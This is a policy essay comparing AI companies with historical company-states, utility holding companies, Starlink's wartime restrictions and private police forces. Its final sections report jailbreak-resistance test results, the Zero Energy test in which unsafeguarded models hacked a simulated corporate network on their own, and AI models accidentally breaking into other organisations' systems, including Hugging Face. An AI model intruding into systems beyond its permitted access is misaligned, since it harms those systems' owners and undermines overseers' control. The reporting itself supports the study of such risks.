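Anyone who compared the number of police on the border with the number needed to guard a railway could have seen the Jameson Raid coming. But the official explanation was plausible, and some of the officials best placed to question it may not have wanted to. Historians still disagree about how much Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary who approved the transfer of land, knew about the plan. The response came much faster than in Bengal. Within the year, a British court had jailed Jameson, Rhodes had resigned as prime minister, and the British government had put its own officer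 in command of the company's armed police. The company had received its charter only seven years earlier, and it continued to govern Southern Rhodesia until 1923.

In the other case, the evidence came from bookkeeping. In the late 1890s Edmund Dene Morel was a clerk at Elder Dempster, the Liverpool shipping line that carried cargo between Antwerp and the Congo Free State. The ships came back full of valuable rubber and ivory, but they went out with guns, ammunition and very few goods that could have paid for such a cargo. If Africans had been selling the rubber freely, the ships should have carried goods of comparable value to the Congo. Those goods could not have been arriving on another line's ships, because Elder Dempster had the contract for the route, and the rubber gatherers did not receive wages in money. Morel concluded that the gatherers were being forced to work.

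Morel had never been to the Congo. His inference worked because he could see both sides of the trade in a supplier's records, which the Congo's rulers could not easily falsify. Missionaries and travellers had already described atrocities there, but the authorities could dismiss each account as hearsay or an isolated abuse. A pattern covering every voyage was harder to dismiss. Even so, the regime lasted about a decade after Morel's discovery. He left the firm in 1901 to campaign in public, the British consul Roger Casement confirmed the abuses in a report published in 1904, and Belgium took over the territory in 1908.

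The Congo Free State was the private possession of King Leopold II of Belgium, whom other governments recognised as its sovereign. It was therefore not a company-state, although Leopold leased large areas to rubber companies that used armed force. The case offers useful evidence about how outsiders can detect coercion, but little about how companies acquire power.

### How far the analogy reaches AI companies

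Dalrymple argues that the largest technology companies have begun to resemble sovereign states and are in many ways as powerful as the East India Company at its height. Part of the argument rests on comparing company valuations with GDP, which is a flawed comparison. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, more carefully compares the East India companies with SpaceX and finds five similarities. Both serve commercial and national purposes at once, operate where there is little law, dominate their markets, blur the line between public and private interests, and benefit from rivalry between great powers.

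Marcuzzi and Terzi use the last of these to explain why governments act late. A government hesitates to restrain its national champion because it might fall behind a foreign rival. Meanwhile it becomes more dependent on the company, which makes restraint even harder. They argue that reform therefore tends to come only after a crisis, and they think the same could happen with AI. Frontier developers fit much of this description. They supply armed forces as well as consumers, few laws apply specifically to their most advanced work, and American politicians worry about losing to China.

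But the paper's historical cases are companies that became powerful, which was unusual. Colley points out that many chartered companies were puny. The Hudson's Bay Company had only sixty agents in the 1670s, and in 1727 the West African kingdom of Dahomey easily expelled the Royal African Company from one of its forts. Treating every charter as a warning would have raised many false alarms. Reform also did not always require a disaster. Enthusiasm for free trade helped end the monopoly on Indian trade in 1813, and the Hudson's Bay Company lost its territory in the 1860s because politicians feared that the United States might move in.

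AI companies have ordinary certificates of incorporation rather than royal charters. This difference matters less than it seems, because the East India Company did not get Bengal from its charter. It conquered the province and then obtained from the Mughal emperor the right to tax it. But the charter had allowed the company to raise the army it used, and no government has given an AI developer anything similar. Marcuzzi and Terzi note that charters also came up for renewal, and that the state could demand concessions each time. A certificate of incorporation normally has no expiry date, so a government has to find another occasion to bargain, such as the renewal of a large contract.

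The lack of territory is a more serious difference. Dalrymple concedes that technology companies have neither land nor standing armies, while the East India Company's army eventually passed 200,000 soldiers, twice the size of Britain's own, according to Common Dreams' report of his essay. He partly offsets this by noting that the US Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as reserve lieutenant colonels in June 2025. But reserve officers take orders from the Army, so the commissions give the government some authority over the executives as well as giving the executives access to the government. Colley offers a better reply when writing about the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, arguing that a modern company-state would not need aircraft carriers or armoured divisions if its technology let it control or subvert other people's. Whether that is possible depends on what a company's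 systems can do, and the chartered companies provide no evidence about that.

Territory also gave the East India Company tax revenue, which the peasants of Bengal could not refuse to pay. The company could use this money to maintain an army, and use the army to conquer more taxpayers. AI developers have to persuade customers and investors to keep paying, and could lose their income in a few months if their customers left. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) notes that Anthropic also depends heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

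Competition is another obstacle. The VOC carried about 72% of the shipping on the Cape route around 1710, and SpaceX launched close to 80% of the mass put into orbit worldwide in 2025. No AI developer has a comparable position, and the US government can choose among several American suppliers. The East India companies' rivals were mostly foreign, and each home government had granted its own company a monopoly. Governments therefore had a reason to protect their companies and no domestic alternative to them. If one American developer moved far ahead of the others, the US government would be much closer to Parliament's position in 1773, with a Chinese rival to fear and no domestic substitute.

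The strongest reason to doubt the analogy is the growth of the state. Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states flourished because governments were weak, and declined as governments learned to raise money and project force themselves. A review of their book *Outsourcing Empire* in the journal Connections adds that when governments revived the company model in the late nineteenth century, they were unwilling to share the powers of war and diplomacy. The modern United States is far stronger than Georgian Britain. Its courts can reach most of the AI developers' servers and staff, and officials don't have to wait ten months for a reply. Dalrymple also concludes that states can control corporations, but thinks they now lack the political nerve.

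Bengal suggests that a government can have enough power to control a company and still fail to do so. By 1773 Parliament had the legal authority, knew what was happening, and had a bankrupt company asking it for money, yet it settled for a weak law. A modern government could make the same choice for the same reasons, and it would also understand the newest AI systems less well than their developers do.

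The analogy fits better for countries that have no frontier developer of their own. StratNews Global's *India’s Second Colonization* summarises an essay by the political scientist Allison Stanger, which compares AI companies in India today with the traders who ended up governing it. Companies have found weak or divided governments abroad easier to overpower than their own. People in those countries also gain less when the company's home government finally steps in. The nawabs of Bengal lost control of their province to the Company in 1757, 27 years before ministers in London gained real supervision over it. After Britain stripped the Company of its Indian territories in 1858, the Crown governed them for another 89 years instead of returning them to Indian rulers.

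## Control of infrastructure: electric utilities then, computing and models now

No AI developer can tax a territory, as the East India Company taxed Bengal. If one gained power over a government, it would probably do so by supplying something the government uses every day and cannot quickly replace. Infrastructure here means any system that many other activities run on, such as a power grid, a satellite network or a data centre.

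Four measures help show how much control a supplier has over its users. The first is the share of a service that it provides. The second is how much of the same work substitutes could do immediately. The third is how long users would need to switch to a full replacement. The fourth is whether the supplier can refuse or slow service to one customer while still serving others.

Suppose a service is worth L dollars a day to a ministry, a substitute could immediately do a fraction q of the work, and a full replacement would take T days. Losing the service would cost the ministry roughly L × (1 − q) × T dollars, a formula that does not include the supplier's market share. If the service is worth $10 million a day, the substitute can do 90% of the work, and the replacement takes ten days, the ministry would lose $10 million. If the substitute can do only 10% of the work and the replacement takes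 300 days, it would lose $2.7 billion.

A supplier's threat to cut off service is more believable if it can cut off a single user. A power company that blacked out a whole city would lose the city's payments, but it would lose almost no revenue by disconnecting one house.

### Insull's pyramid

Americans faced this problem with electricity a century ago. Samuel Insull, Thomas Edison's former secretary, took over a small Chicago electricity company in 1892 and made it the city's monopoly supplier. In 1912 he founded Middle West Utilities, a holding company (a company that mainly owns shares in other companies), and used it to buy local utilities across the country. By 1932 the eight largest holding-company groups controlled almost three-quarters of the privately owned electricity business in the United States.

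A holding company could control far more property than its owners had paid for. A local utility might have power stations and wires worth $100 million. If it raised half of that by selling bonds and non-voting shares, its voting shares would be worth $50 million, and a little over $25 million would buy control. If a holding company bought that stake and raised half the money with its own bonds and non-voting shares, control of the holding company would cost about $6.25 million. A second holding company on top would bring the price down to $1.56 million, and a third to about $390,000, which would be enough to choose the managers of the $100 million utility. In practice even less would do, because the other shareholders were too scattered to act together.

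The same structure multiplied profits and losses. Suppose the bonds and non-voting shares pay 5%. If the utility earns 7% on its property, its voting shares earn 9%, because their owners also keep the 2% left over from the borrowed half. The voting shares of the three holding companies earn 13%, 21% and 37%. If the utility's return falls to 4%, its voting shares earn 3%, the first holding company's earn 1%, and the second holding company cannot pay its interest. A modest fall in earnings could therefore bankrupt the top of a pyramid while the power stations at the bottom still made money. Middle West Utilities went into receivership in April 1932.

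Customers could do little about any of this, because the local utility was usually a monopoly. State commissions regulated the utilities' prices but usually had no authority over the holding companies. A holding company could sell management and engineering services to the utilities it controlled, and the utilities could try to recover the cost from their customers. Federal Trade Commission (1935) found that profits on these services in some cases ranged from 50% to over 300% of the cost of providing them. Many utilities had signed away their main functions, leaving the state with "only a hollow corporate shell" to regulate.

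### The inquiry and the 1935 Act

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, opened its hearings in 1928 after a Senate resolution. According to the commission's own history, several progressive senators wanted the Senate to hold the hearings instead, because they doubted that the agency could handle financial abuses. The commission's great advantage was access to the companies' own books, which its accountants, engineers and economists used as their main source. The companies' lawyers could cross-examine its staff in public. By September 1935 the hearings had produced some 48,000 pages of testimony and 6,400 exhibits.

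The first phase dealt with the industry's publicity campaign in schools, colleges and the press, as Time's *Power Probe* recounts. Time describes the National Electric Light Association, the trade body behind the work in schools and colleges, as controlled by Insull. In May 1931, revelations about ties between utilities and newspapers led to five front-page headlines in the New York Times. One of the campaign's main targets was public ownership of electricity, the most realistic substitute for the private companies. City-owned systems also weakened the holding companies' claim that local utilities needed their expertise, because the commission could point to large independent and municipal systems that managed without it.

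The commission concluded that holding companies had so far done the public more harm than good, and recommended taxing them and banning certain practices. The Public Utility Holding Company Act followed in 1935. According to Encyclopedia.pub, it limited holding companies to a single state, where a state regulator could supervise them effectively, and broke up those with more than two tiers. It also aimed to keep them from running unregulated businesses alongside regulated ones. Between 1938 and 1958, the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18.

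Congress passed the Act 23 years after Insull founded Middle West, seven years after the hearings began and three years after the crash. As with the East India Company, a financial collapse helped push legislators to act when they already had much of the information. But taking back control was far easier than in Bengal, because the power stations, wires and repair crews stayed in place while the shares changed hands. A government could in principle restructure an AI company's ownership in the same way. However, a power station is still useful after ten years, while a frontier model falls behind within months unless its researchers keep working.

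### Chips and the concentration index

Frontier models run on specialised chips, and Nvidia sells most of them. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026. Economists often describe such markets with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the sellers' percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. Nvidia's 83% share contributes 83², or 6,889. The remaining 17% adds at most 289 points if one company holds it all, and almost nothing if many small companies share it, so the total lies between 6,889 and 7,178. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

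A company's share of the chip market by value depends on the prices used to calculate it. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay for them. But it values the chips Google designs for its own use at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, which includes no profit for Google. If Nvidia sold chips for $40,000 each and Google paid $15,000 each for the same number of equally powerful chips, Nvidia would have 73% of the market by value but only half of the computing power. Epoch AI plans to adjust the prices it uses as Google begins selling chips to outsiders. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips.

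Even with perfect data, the index would not measure buyers' dependence on a seller, because it contains no information about buyers. A company that sold 83% of the country's table salt would also contribute 6,889 points, but its customers could buy from someone else the next day. Switching to another kind of AI chip means rewriting and retesting software, and the new chips may not be available for months.

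Substitutes are improving. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, quotes Google's finance chief as saying that the company first delivered its chips to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, though the sums were small. China's government has pushed data centres to use domestic chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share there has fallen below 60%. Tom's Hardware also puts Chinese data-centre chips five to ten years behind Nvidia's and AMD's. A government can therefore reduce its dependence this way but may have to accept worse equipment.

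Nvidia and alternatives such as AMD and Google also all rely on TSMC, which makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, as Stead and Hobbs note. An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would interrupt supply from all three, even though an index that counts chip designers treats them as separate sources.

A chip seller can cut off a customer only slowly. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips, but the customer keeps the ones it already bought, which generally last several years. A refusal would affect an AI developer sooner than most buyers, because the industry is growing so fast that chips shipped in the last two years make up most of the world's stock. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the weaker position here, since their suppliers could limit their growth and nobody depends on either company for chips.

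### Cloud computing and company power plants

Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet. New Space Economy, citing Synergy Research Group, puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at about $129 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with Amazon at 28%, Microsoft at 21% and Google at 14%. The squares of their shares add 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421 points to the concentration index. If no other seller is larger than Google, the total is at most 1,894 and probably much closer to 1,421.

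The index therefore makes cloud computing look far less worrying than chips, but for a single customer, cloud computing may be the greater worry. A large organisation can need many months to move its data and software to another cloud, while its current provider can suspend its account much sooner. In January 2021, Amazon gave Parler about a day's notice before suspending its account.

These shares cover all kinds of cloud computing. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated, and most belong to a few companies that use them and rent them out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone at over two-thirds. These figures are hard to reconcile because together they would leave very little for Meta, which Epoch AI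 lists among the four largest owners.

Developers rent much of this capacity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and SpaceX now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. Google and SpaceX each have both a frontier laboratory and infrastructure that rival developers use. A developer in that position could slow a competitor without having a better model, although it would lose rent and might face an antitrust case.

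Electricity is a further constraint. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre needs roughly twice the maximum power rating of its chips, because of cooling and other equipment. A million chips rated at 700 watts each would therefore need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Some companies have stopped waiting for utilities to provide enough power. Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, installed gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. In December 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent, agreed to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, a company that develops power plants alongside data centres. Microsoft has contracted for 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which another company owns.

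A power plant that serves only its owner's data centre makes the owner harder to restrain, because the local utility can no longer limit its growth by refusing a connection, but it gives the owner no control over other people. The government can still restrain the owner in other ways, since turbines need air permits and usually a gas pipeline. If a developer's plant also supplied the surrounding towns, residents would depend on an AI company for electricity, much as Insull's customers depended on him, and officials would have to consider the towns' power supply before acting against the data centre. Congress repealed the Holding Company Act in 2005, although federal and state regulators still supervise the sale of power.

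### Governments that rely on particular models

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. That December it opened a chatbot service to about three million staff, starting with Google's Gemini. The contracts are small by military standards, and with four suppliers, no company has a share of this market close to Nvidia's share of the AI chip market.

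Contract values are a poor guide to dependence, however, because a government can rely heavily on a model that it pays little for. A ministry usually comes to depend on a particular model through many small choices. Programmers write instructions tailored to it, security officials approve it for classified networks, and staff learn which of its answers to distrust. A rival model may score just as well on public tests and still need months of checking before the ministry can use it for the same work. The Pentagon ran into some of these difficulties when it began removing Anthropic's models from defence systems.

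A developer's ability to cut off a government depends on where the model runs. If the government sends its requests to the developer's servers, the developer can refuse them, slow them down or change the model overnight. If the government runs its own copy on its own machines, the developer cannot withdraw it so easily, but the copy will still have whatever limits the developer trained into it. Those limits can block help with planning a certain kind of operation while everything else works normally. An electricity company cannot restrict particular uses in this way, because the same current can power a hospital or an arms factory.

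Outsiders have no good measure of this dependence, and governments may not have one either. The most direct test is to switch the model off for a day and see what stops working, as hospitals cut their mains power to test their back-up generators.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX has already restricted Starlink, its internet service, while Ukraine's army was using it in battle. Starlink runs on satellites in low orbit, and Ukraine's forces have relied on it since 2022. By July 2025 SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, about two-thirds of all active ones (Roulette, Bryan-Low and Balmforth, 2025, *Musk cuts Starlink access during Ukraine counteroffensive*, Reuters investigation).

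Three people familiar with the order told Roulette and colleagues that in late September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to recapture. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian troops lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk has said he was worried about Russian escalation, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026).

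Musk later used the same control in Ukraine's favour. In February 2026 he cut off Russian forces that had been using Starlink. *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia* (Taradiuk and Zadorozhnyy, 2026) calls this decision crucial to Ukraine's successes this year. But he would not let Ukraine use Starlink to guide strikes inside Russia, and in July President Zelensky asked President Trump to help get his permission (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat*, 2026). A Ukrainian official told Taradiuk and Zadorozhnyy that Musk's representatives said the decision belonged to the Trump administration, while the administration indicated that it belonged to SpaceX.

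The most recent dispute began in October 2026 and involved Starshield, a military version of the service that Ukraine also uses to control drones that intercept Russian attack drones. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cannot use Starlink for long-range strikes on Russia* (2026) dates the first reports of trouble to 14 October, when connections were dropping at speeds above about 160 kilometres an hour. This made the interceptors less effective against Russia's jet-powered drones. Service returned to normal on 24 October, after senators from both parties reportedly threatened to block Trump's nominees.

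Nobody has established who ordered the limit. Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled the civilian service, and said Ukraine had broken the terms of use by launching offensive drone strikes with it. He also said the US government controlled Starshield. Trump denied making the decision, while Vice President Vance hinted that the White House and Musk had coordinated, according to ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, disputed Musk's claim about the strikes. He said civilian terminals already stopped working above 70 to 90 kilometres an hour in Ukraine and did not work in Russia at all, so long-range strikes with them were physically impossible.

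Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, quotes Musk as saying that the commercial service is for "civilian or defensive use", but under Starlink's published terms it is not intended for offensive or defensive weaponry. Read literally, the terms would also rule out a drone that shoots down missiles, so Ukraine's air defences had been relying on the company's tolerance whenever they used the civilian service.

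Nine senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out whether US officials had been involved. In late October the inspector general declined and referred them to the Air Force. The Starshield limits were back by 13 November, as Bellini reported in *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine as senators demand to know* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026), SpaceX said it had made no change, and two senators asked the company to keep its records and answer questions by the end of the month.

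If SpaceX imposed the October limit by itself, a company restricted another country's air defence for ten days during a war, and the US government either could not or would not stop it sooner. That would be a strong candidate for quasi-sovereign power, at least over Ukraine. If the US government ordered the limit, it held the power and exercised it through SpaceX. The effects on Ukrainian soldiers were the same in either case, and they noticed almost immediately because their drones lost contact. Neither the soldiers at the time nor American senators a month later could tell who was responsible.

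Ukraine has begun to look for a substitute for Starlink. After the October slowdown, the Finnish satellite company Iceye announced that it would work with Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry to explore a satellite network under Ukrainian control. Building a large enough constellation would probably take years.

### Whether reliance turns into rule-setting

Starlink's terms of use, an ordinary commercial document, became part of an argument about which weapons a country at war could use. *The Invisible Charter* argues more generally that countries which cannot audit, copy or refuse the AI systems of frontier laboratories will first depend on them technically, then accept their norms, and finally lose control over their own thinking. Stead and Hobbs similarly warn that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms to governments and resist regulation.

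The mechanism is plausible, and the formula for the cost of losing a service suggests how much leverage it could give a supplier. A ministry that would lose $10 million by being cut off will accept a new condition from its supplier if the condition costs less than that, and otherwise it will leave. A ministry that would lose $2.7 billion could be made to accept much more expensive conditions. The supplier does not need to threaten anyone, because officials can work out for themselves which policies would cause trouble with it.

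Falling AI prices benefit customers but can also give them less reason to switch suppliers. According to Stanford University's AI Index, using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. A company whose prices fall that fast does not look like a monopolist exploiting its customers, but they may still find it hard to justify leaving. Suppose a ministry pays $10 million a year for a model, a rival charges $4 million, and switching would cost $30 million in retraining and testing. The savings would cover the cost of switching in five years. If both prices fell by nine-tenths, the yearly saving would shrink to $600,000 and covering that cost would take fifty years, unless AI also made it cheaper to rewrite the ministry's software.

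Rival suppliers are better protection because they allow a substitute to take over more of the work immediately. Several developers now sell models that could do most government work, which is a strong reason to doubt that any one of them could impose rules on a large state. This protection would weaken if all of them adopted the same conditions of use, or if one gained a large lead in capability. It is also weaker outside the United States, where a ministry that switches from one American model to another remains just as dependent on Washington.

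Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, go further by removing the developer's ability to cut a user off. Once a government has a copy on its own machines, the developer cannot remotely withdraw it or tighten its terms. The government still needs chips, electricity and people who know how to run the model. The best open models are also some months behind the best closed ones. That lag hardly matters for many purposes, such as processing pension claims, but it matters a great deal in cyber defence, where attackers may be using newer models.

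## Private force: guards, intelligence work and cyber capability

A company that runs satellites or data centres can hurt its customers by withdrawing a service, but force also works on people who never bought anything from the company. When a company hires armed guards or builds a powerful hacking tool, it helps to ask separately whether it can protect its own people and property, whether it can coerce outsiders, and whether it has legal authority to do so. An unarmed warehouse guard protects the building but is no danger to anyone who stays away. A criminal gang can coerce people without any authority. A lone park ranger has the authority to arrest people but could do little against a crowd.

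### Pinkertons and company policemen

American employers used several kinds of private force between the 1860s and the 1930s. Pinkerton's National Detective Agency, founded in Chicago in the 1850s, supplied them with guards and spies. In July 1892, during a dispute with its workers at Homestead, near Pittsburgh, Carnegie Steel sent about 300 Pinkerton agents up the river by barge. Workers met them at the landing, about ten people died in the fighting, and the agents surrendered. The agents had rifles but no police powers in Pennsylvania. The company regained its mill only when the governor sent in thousands of state militia. The following year Congress barred the federal government from hiring Pinkerton agents.

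Pennsylvania also let employers hire men who did have police powers. A law of 1865 allowed railroads to organise their own police, and an amendment in 1866 extended this to mines, furnaces and rolling mills. The companies chose and paid the men. From 1871 the state charged a dollar for each commission, and it issued 7,632 in all. Officially the Coal and Iron Police existed to protect company property, but companies also used them to break strikes and evict strikers' families from company houses. In 1897 a posse of sheriff's deputies and company police fired on unarmed strikers marching to the town of Lattimer, killing at least nineteen. No court convicted any of the gunmen.

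In the 1870s the Pinkerton spy James McParland infiltrated the Molly Maguires, a secret society that mine owners blamed for murders in the coalfields. The state hanged twenty suspected members. John P. Lavelle, a judge in one of the counties involved, later wrote that "the state provided only the courtroom and the gallows". Company police had made the arrests, and coal company lawyers had prosecuted the cases.

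The state could have taken this authority back at any time. After a long strike in 1902, a presidential commission recommended abolishing the Coal and Iron Police. Pennsylvania set up a state police force in 1905, but it often worked alongside the company men instead of replacing them. In 1929 company policemen beat the miner John Barcoski to death, and their acquittal on charges of first-degree murder caused public outrage. In 1931 Governor Gifford Pinchot refused to issue or renew commissions, and the system ended without a new law.

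By the strict definition, the coal companies did not have quasi-sovereign power over Pennsylvania, because a governor could revoke their police powers. They kept those powers for 66 years because most governors did not want to revoke them. Miners lived under company police for 28 years after an official inquiry recommended abolishing those forces.

### What the tear gas invoices revealed

In 1936 the US Senate set up a committee under Robert La Follette Jr. of Wisconsin to investigate how employers fought unions. Several detective agencies destroyed their files before the investigators arrived, and the committee's staff pieced some of the files back together from torn scraps. Tear gas makers had kept sales records, which the committee could compare with what employers admitted to owning.

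It found that employers and police forces bought about $1.25 million worth of gas and gas equipment between 1933 and mid-1937, mostly during strikes or when they expected one. Republic Steel, the largest buyer, bought four times as much as the largest police buyer. Another steelmaker, Youngstown Sheet and Tube, owned 8 machine guns, 369 rifles, 190 shotguns and 450 revolvers.

None of these purchases alone proves that a company meant to coerce anyone, since factories do need guards. Inferring that intent depends on whether the quantity, type and timing of the weapons purchases fit the need for guards. Machine guns are of little use against theft, and theft does not increase during wage negotiations. An observer could have made the same comparison between purchases and security needs before the Jameson Raid.

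Buying gas was normal by then, which made the stockpiles easier to overlook. Longreads recounts that an army officer named Fries and two allies began a publicity campaign for "war gases for peace time use" in the autumn of 1919. The committee also reported years late. Republic had been buying gas since 1933, and in May 1937 Chicago police, using some of the company's supplies, killed ten demonstrators outside its plant.

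Insiders noticed the Pinkertons' spying on unions before the Senate inquiry. Morris Friedman, McParland's former stenographer, published an account of it in 1907, almost thirty years earlier.

### Guards at AI companies

AI companies pay to protect their executives. In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.75 million protecting Dario Amodei and $1.29 million protecting its president, Daniela Amodei (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, citing Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Meta spent about $22.5 million protecting Mark Zuckerberg and his family that year, not counting private aircraft.

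These sums pay for very few people compared with Jameson's force of about 500 men. One guard post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or a little over four full-time guards. If each guard costs $200,000 a year, $2.75 million pays for about fourteen, enough for three posts. The true number is probably lower, because the money also covered home surveillance and cars with drivers.

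The threats are real enough to explain the spending. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Days later a man followed an employee into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office and told a guard that a top executive was going to be killed. Companies in other industries also commonly protect their executives, so a bodyguard is not a sign that a company is turning into a state. The Advisors' Blog's *Personal Security* (2026) cites a study of America's 500 leading listed companies in which the share that paid for their chief executive's personal security rose from 35% to 54% in a year.

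The figures are incomplete, however. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla disclosed only $500,000 for protecting Elon Musk in 2024, but according to TechStory he relies heavily on his own security company. American securities rules require companies to report spending on an executive's bodyguards because the protection counts as part of the executive's pay. Data centre guards are an ordinary business expense, which companies do not have to list separately.

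None of these records shows an AI company with a force meant to coerce outsiders, but they would be unlikely to reveal one because they omit weapons, training and contracts with guard companies. The La Follette investigators got round a similar problem by going to the sellers, and anyone who suspected an AI company of building such a force could start there too.

### Former officials and threat-intelligence teams

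AI companies have also recruited people from the armed forces and intelligence services. The best-known is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. He had led both the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking and electronic spying service, and the military's Cyber Command. Foreign governments have strong reasons to try to steal a frontier model, so a developer needs people who understand how spies work. Former officials lose their legal powers when they leave government, but they keep their knowledge and contacts. Observers can therefore learn more from the work these people are hired to do than from their previous jobs.

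Some of this work resembles counter-intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic have threat-intelligence teams that look for customers who use their models for hacking, fraud or propaganda. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to hacking groups working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude. It said it had banned the accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities.

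Naming the foreign state behind an attack used to be mostly a government's job, though private security companies have done it for years. The Pinkertons' spies joined unions under false names. An AI company's investigators need no disguise because they examine what customers have typed into the company's own product, and people confide a great deal in chatbots. In August 2026, a Claude user claimed in a chat that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported the chat to the police and banned the account. The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking.

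A ban by the company is a fairly weak sanction, since the customer can often go to a rival or use an open-weight model. The consequences are more serious when the police act on a company's report, but then public officials decide what happens to the person, and a court can overrule them. American law generally gives a company more freedom to search its own systems than it gives the police. If officials came to rely on such reports for searches they could not lawfully make themselves, the company's teams would be performing a public function under weaker rules.

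The teams also influence who can use a model for hacking. OpenAI refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and monitors those users more closely. It reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards limit customers but do not stop a developer from running a version of the model without them.

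### The Zero Energy test

In November 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested versions without safeguards on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months designing, building and securing. Earlier test networks, known as cyber ranges, contained a planted weakness, but Zero Energy did not, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

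*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed against a much smaller and weakly defended network.

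The task was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team might have noticed the intrusion during those 15 hours and shut the model out. Every run also attacked the same network. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a success rate of at least 78% against Zero Energy, at 95% confidence, but they don't show how often the model would defeat a different company's defences.

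A second set of tests used more varied targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

The AI Security Institute said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second condition, because it was one company's network and the models had to find their own way through it.

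Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally got into other people's computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. None of these cases shows a company trying to coerce anyone.

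At the median cost in the British test, a thousand attacks would come to $168,000, which is trivial for a company with OpenAI's revenue. Purchase records would not reveal the attacks. Republic Steel had to order its gas from a supplier, but a developer could attack outsiders with the same model, chips and electricity it uses to serve customers. The best evidence would be in the company's own logs, which record who ran which version of a model and for what purpose.

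### The cryptography disclosure

Four days after the British institute published its results, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages private and lets computers check who sent them. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and posed no immediate threat to the public.

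They did not name the affected algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two advances in code-breaking that its researchers made with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected any system then in use. Withholding the more dangerous results is sensible, but it means the public cannot judge how dangerous they are.

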